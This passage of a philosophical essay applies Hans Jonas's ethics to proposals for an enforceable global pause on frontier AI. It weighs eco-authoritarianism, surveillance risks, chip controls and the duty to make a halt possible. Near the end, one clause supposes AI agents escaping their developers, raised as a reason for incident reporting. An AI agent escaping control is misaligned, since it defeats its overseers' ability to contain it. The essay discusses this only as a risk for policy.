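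Gasser was right about the six-month pause, because nobody could have found the world's AI chips, trained inspectors and negotiated with China in that time. But this doesn't show that states could never enforce a halt, and he offers no argument against building an enforcement system over several years. His own red lines would also need enforcement. One of his examples is a ban on autonomous weapons, and an army could probably hide the software in a drone more easily than a company could hide a large data centre. His stronger point is that the argument over a moratorium distracted people from the standards, audits and tests that regulators could already use in 2023.

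### Jonas and the well-meaning tyrant

Jonas also worried that societies would not restrain themselves. In his 1979 book he asked whether Marxist or capitalist states would cope better with the ecological crisis. *La sabiduría del temor* ("The Wisdom of Fear"; Coronel Tarancón, 2023) sets out the advantages Jonas saw in a Marxism without utopian hopes. A Marxist state of this kind could plan its economy around people's needs instead of profit. It could impose unpopular measures, and people might bear lasting sacrifices better if everybody shared them equally.

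Dinneen (2014) reports in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas even considered the merits of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". Jonas also thought that leaders might have to trick people into living frugally. He wondered whether politics would eventually have nothing better to offer than a "noble lie" like the one in Plato's *Republic*, where the rulers tell citizens a myth about their origins so that they will accept their place in the city.

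The political scientist Kerry Whiteside concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to eco-authoritarianism, the view that only an authoritarian state can protect the natural world. On that reasoning, if most people can't follow the science and won't limit themselves, someone who does understand it will have to force them to. Whiteside also complained that Jonas compared democracies as they are with an idealised communist state.

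Dinneen defends Jonas against both charges. He points out that Jonas did discuss the failings of actual communist regimes, and he reads the passages on tyranny as an example of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described a tyranny to frighten his readers into acting while they still had a choice, much as Aldous Huxley described a society of contented, engineered people in *Brave New World*. Dinneen notes that Jonas hoped "the grim truth" might inspire people too, so that nobody would need to lie to them.

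This defence is only partly convincing. Jonas probably wanted people to restrain themselves so that nobody would have to force them. But he also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which accepts compulsion. Dinneen himself asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny.

His reading also creates a problem for anyone who uses Jonas in the debate about AI. If Jonas exaggerated a political danger for its good effects, readers may suspect that his followers exaggerate other dangers for the same reason. People who warn about extinction need the public to believe their evidence, and a single noble lie could destroy that trust. Dinneen mentions Marianna Gensabella Furnari, who finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it forces people into a responsibility they should take on freely. This is the best objection, since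 it comes from Jonas's own theory. He wanted to preserve beings who can be responsible, and people can't take responsibility for a decision if their leaders deceive them about it.

Coronel Tarancón thinks that societies do not have to choose between freedom and survival, because a democratic government with strong powers is not authoritarian if it acts on what scientists have established. He observes that during the Covid-19 pandemic people mostly tolerated drastic measures where they trusted the scientists, and saw them as arbitrary where they did not. He also argues that a powerful government would probably lead to catastrophe, but that carrying on as before certainly would.

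Coronel Tarancón is writing about climate change, and his argument is much weaker when applied to AI. Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey think AI will probably not cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a catastrophe is far from guaranteed. He would also reject any fear that the international scientific community does not support, and AI researchers are divided. A government that wanted exceptional powers to stop AI could not yet claim the consensus he requires.

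A pause on frontier AI also gives less reason for tyranny than Jonas's ecological crisis did. He feared that voters would never agree to consume less. A pause would mainly restrict a few companies, and most people's daily lives would stay the same, though they would have to wait for the benefits of new AI. Dictatorships might even be worse partners in a pause than democracies. Inspectors depend on whistleblowers, journalists and courts to find out about secret projects, and a government that can silence them can hide a data centre more easily.

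### Would enforcement damage what it protects?

A pause could still do harm if enforcing it required a surveillance state. Jonas wanted to protect "genuine human life", so survival under a permanent police regime would not satisfy him. Barnett and Scher compare the danger of "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions such as a stable global dictatorship, with other dangers in four possible futures. In one, states build the Off Switch and use it. In another, the US government races to develop advanced AI and take control of it worldwide. In a third, private development continues with little regulation, much as it does now. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

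| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements, so the table is not independent evidence that a halt is safe. Their concession about lock-in is more interesting. It is the only danger they do not rate as low under a halt, and they rate it no lower than under light regulation. Scher and Abecassis likewise accept in their draft that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would.

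Some parts of the agreement would restrict people's freedom more than others. Very few people own more than 16 advanced AI chips, and a company that has to keep that many in a monitored building is in much the same position as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. The limit would inconvenience universities and small firms, but it hardly threatens what makes life human.

The restrictions on research are more worrying. Jonas's argument that experiments are actions supports limits on training runs, but it gives much less support to a ban on developing algorithms, because someone can work out a better training method on paper. To enforce such a ban, officials would have to find out what mathematicians were thinking about and whom they told. A state that did this for decades could damage the capacity for independent judgement that Jonas wanted to save. If chip controls alone could maintain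 the halt for long enough, his followers should prefer them, even if the halt would be somewhat easier to evade.

The draft would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would be the first members of its executive council, which could add others when it saw fit, and they would decide how much computing everyone else may do. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that they can change the rules quickly. People in Brazil or Nigeria would have no vote on these rules, although they have none on today's training runs either. Because the two rivals distrust each other, they are unlikely to combine into a single world tyranny. Either could also end the agreement by leaving it, which makes it fragile but less dangerous to freedom.

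### Can people have a duty to do what seems impossible?

Many philosophers hold that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If states cannot sustain a pause, it seems to follow that they have no duty to try, and Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible would fully answer Jonas.

As Coronel Tarancón explains, Kant held that if people have a duty, they must be able to fulfil it. Jonas reversed this into "you ought, because you can". He meant that people already exercise enormous power in the world, and that having this power makes them responsible for its effects. AI companies have the power to train more capable models, so on his view they already have a duty to control its effects.

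An industry-wide pause requires everyone to act together, but any company can stop its own training tomorrow, though it might lose money and fall behind its competitors. If Jonas's ban applies to a training run, the company must not carry it out, and it can't excuse itself by saying that somebody else would have done so. Most people reject this excuse from a man who sells a gun to a murderer and says the shop next door would have sold him one.

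A global halt is different, because no company or country can bring one about alone. A government that tries and fails has not broken any duty, but one that never tries is harder to excuse, because people created most of the obstacles. Someone who has spent the money he owes still has the debt, and he has to start earning to repay it. Likewise, if states can't verify a halt because nobody knows where the chips are, those who accept Jonas's argument have a reason to start tracking them. The AI company employees who asked for tools to slow development wanted something similar. Barnett and Scher think that even people who see no need for a halt now should want humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

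The analogy with debt has a weakness, because repaying half a debt still helps, whereas a pause that only the careful developers join may be worse than none. Gasser would add that diplomats who spend months on an agreement nobody signs could have spent that time on audits and safety rules. A duty to make a pause possible therefore can't require people to pursue it no matter what they give up. They should begin with measures that are useful even if a pause never happens. A register of large chip clusters would help the police investigate AI-assisted crime, and a reliable way to report incidents would help every developer whose agents escape.

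Some competitors may never accept that the shared risk is a decisive reason to pause, and then counting chips will not be enough to make a pause work. It would still help the others judge whom they are racing against and how far ahead they are. If Anthropic will pause only when it has a significant lead, for example, it needs to know whether it has one.
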